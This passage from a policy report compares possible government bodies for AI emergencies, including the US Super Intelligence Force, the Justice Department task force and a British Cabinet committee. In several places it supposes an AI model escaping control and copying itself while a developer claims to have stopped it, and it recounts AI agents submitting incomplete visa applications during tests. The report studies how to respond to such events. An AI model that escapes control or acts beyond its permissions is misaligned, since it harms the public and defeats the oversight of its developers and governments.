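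Companies may not want to describe faults in unreleased models in front of their competitors. Officials could meet each company separately first and bring only the common patterns to the full meeting. If the weekly search for the worst plausible explanation produces 52 alarming assessments in a year, the official in charge might also stop treating any of them as urgent. The council would have to keep a record of which past warnings had come true.

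### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a different kind of body, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. According to Trump's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), the force reports to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Hindustan Times reports that Vice President JD Vance and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, are also members.

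So far, the Force's only known crisis work is to study the problem. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the Force will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and failures, and recommend better ways to respond, including under existing legal powers. According to the Hindustan Times, its charter also raises the question of whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. The Force has 120 days to submit its findings, so they are due around 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

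None of these accounts describes a power for the Force to convene the NSC, direct an agency or give orders to a company. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that Trump's post did not indicate what authority the Force would have. Democrats in Congress have questioned whether it will produce real safeguards.

Clayton has nonetheless started to act like someone with a crisis role. Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Clayton said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected, fix its systems and stop it happening again. He called incident reporting and response a central priority. The episode suggests that a company will follow his instructions without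 a legal order, at least when doing so costs it little, but it is weak evidence that a company would withdraw a profitable model because he asked.

In the escaped-copy case, Clayton could ring the company's chief executive and then the President before a committee could meet. That speed is useful, but Marco Rubio convenes the Principals Committee, so the two men might start separate responses. They should agree in writing now which of them calls the meeting and which brings the technical assessment.

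Kupor's place in the Force may matter because his office can authorise a new Schedule A category for AI specialists in a crisis, which the Institute for Law & AI recommends as a quicker alternative to legislation. The Force could therefore set up part of a reserve before its report is due.

A month later, on 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which includes the FBI and will be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it will coordinate AI investigations and stop them from interfering with each other. Prosecutors may have to notify it before they open a case. Prior notice is sensible for a year-long fraud investigation, but in an emergency the FBI should be able to ask a judge for a warrant first and tell the task force afterwards.

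### Britain's AI Cabinet committee

Andy Burnham announced the Cabinet committee on AI on 30 November 2026 and will chair it himself. Downing Street says the committee's purpose is to make the most of AI's opportunities while managing it safely. The announcement gives the committee no duties in an emergency.

On the first day of an AI emergency, the National Security Council would probably have nothing to do. COBR has the secretariat, up-to-date information and practice in handling emergencies, and the Prime Minister could chair it just as easily. If both committees met, ministers would have the same discussion twice and officials might not know which committee's decision to follow.

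Before an emergency, however, the new committee could choose a lead department for loss of control, approve the triggers and holding actions that officials may use before ministers meet, and make sure somebody rehearses them. Departments often avoid such decisions because they cost money and invite blame, but a committee chaired by the Prime Minister can make them binding. The committee also exists to promote AI, though, so preparing for emergencies could easily become a lower priority.

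### How the designs compare

The table compares the five designs on speed, authority, access to developers, upkeep between emergencies and overlap with existing bodies. The ratings are judgements, because neither government has used any of these designs in a major AI emergency.

| Design | Speed | Authority | Access to developers | Upkeep in quiet years | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI annex | Minutes, if staff have practised | Only what leaders have already delegated | A list of telephone numbers | Cheap, but easily forgotten | Little |
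| Planning cell | Hours | None of its own, but close to leaders | Regular contact | A few salaries; other crises may take the staff | Some, with AISI or CAISI |
| Technical unit on call | Under an hour | None over departments or companies | Good if it already tests their models | A rota is affordable; full shifts are expensive | Little if AISI or CAISI runs it |
| Reserve of specialists | About a day with clearances; months without | Advice only | Good, but with conflicts of interest | Training, retainers and renewed clearances | Little |
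| Senior political body | Hours; up to a week for a weekly council | The most | Chief executives | Cheap, but leaders lose interest | A lot, with the NSC or COBR |

The bodies with the most authority tend to know the least about the technology, and the technical bodies have no power to give orders. No design does well on every criterion, but several can be combined cheaply. A planning cell could write the annex, a rota at AISI or CAISI could supply the first assessment, and a small reserve could provide relief shifts. All three could work for the NSC or COBR, which already have access to people with the necessary authority.

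A new political body is the quickest kind of unit to announce, but it adds the least. Presidents can also abolish such bodies as quickly as they create them. Biden's 2024 national security memo ordered agencies to form an AI National Security Coordination Group within 45 days, The Decoder reported. Trump's June 2026 memo replaced Biden's, and his administration has since set up two bodies to coordinate AI policy. After each change, companies have to work out again whom to call.

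CNAS uses the history of aviation to argue for clearer leadership. Before 1958, several American agencies and the armed forces shared responsibility for aviation, fought over priorities and enforced the rules poorly. Congress then created the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and flying grew safer and more popular. CNAS accepts that aircraft fail in more obvious ways than AI systems do. The example is also more relevant to everyday safety than to crises. On 11 September 2001, more than 40 years after its creation, the FAA knew that United 93 had been hijacked, but its headquarters never asked for military help.

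### The case for relying on general machinery

All-hazards planning prepares one system for every kind of emergency, and its supporters have good reasons to oppose a separate AI unit. Most of what a government does in a crisis depends on the consequences. If hospitals lose their computers, it has to divert ambulances and reassure patients, whether the cause was an AI agent, a criminal or a faulty update. A team that has done this in a dozen other emergencies will do it better than an AI unit handling its first after a three-year wait.

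Officials may not know that AI is involved in an emergency. The British government took four days to say publicly that AI tools had probably helped the attackers at the Department for Work and Pensions. If an AI unit had waited until AI's role was clear, it would have arrived after the department had contained the damage. A biological attack would look like an outbreak of disease at first, and health agencies would be well into their response before anyone asked whether the attackers had used a chatbot.

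A unit designed for one threat may also prepare for the wrong version of it. *Building AI surge capacity* describes seven possible AI crises but acknowledges that a real crisis may not resemble any of them. This is a reason to build general skills that are useful in any crisis, such as gathering facts quickly and getting departments to act together.

New units also compete for scarce people. If the White House or Cabinet Office hired ten good AI specialists for a crisis team, most would probably come from CAISI, AISI or the intelligence agencies, and the government as a whole would have no more expertise than before. The specialists would have little to do in a quiet year. The best would leave, and the government might close the unit in the next budget round, much as the NSC dissolved its pandemic directorate in 2018. Each new body also adds a meeting and a handover. On 11 September 2001,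 officials already had three separate conference calls and couldn't get the right people onto a single call.

These objections are strong against a new command structure but much weaker against specialists who advise the existing one, because all-hazards systems already rely on such people. COBR can manage a flood because the Environment Agency employs hydrologists, and an epidemic because the health agencies employ epidemiologists. The US Department of Energy keeps scientists on call because general crisis managers are not expected to judge whether a homemade nuclear device would work. AISI and CAISI employ the equivalent specialists for AI, but neither has said publicly that any of them are on call for emergencies.

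General crisis management skills also don't help much with the cause of the emergency. An experienced crisis manager can run a meeting about an escaped model well and still not know to question the developer's claim to have stopped every copy. Ministers can do without a hydrologist for the first hour of a flood, but they need technical experts sooner in an AI emergency because a system that is still running may spread during that hour.

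The hardest objection for supporters of a specialist unit is that AI's role is discovered late, but a rule in the annex could meet much of it. Duty officers would call an AI specialist whenever a cyberattack moved unusually fast or had no obvious human operator, without waiting for proof that AI was involved. In the Department for Work and Pensions case, they would have called on the Thursday. Most of these calls would be unnecessary, but each would take perhaps half an hour of a specialist's time.
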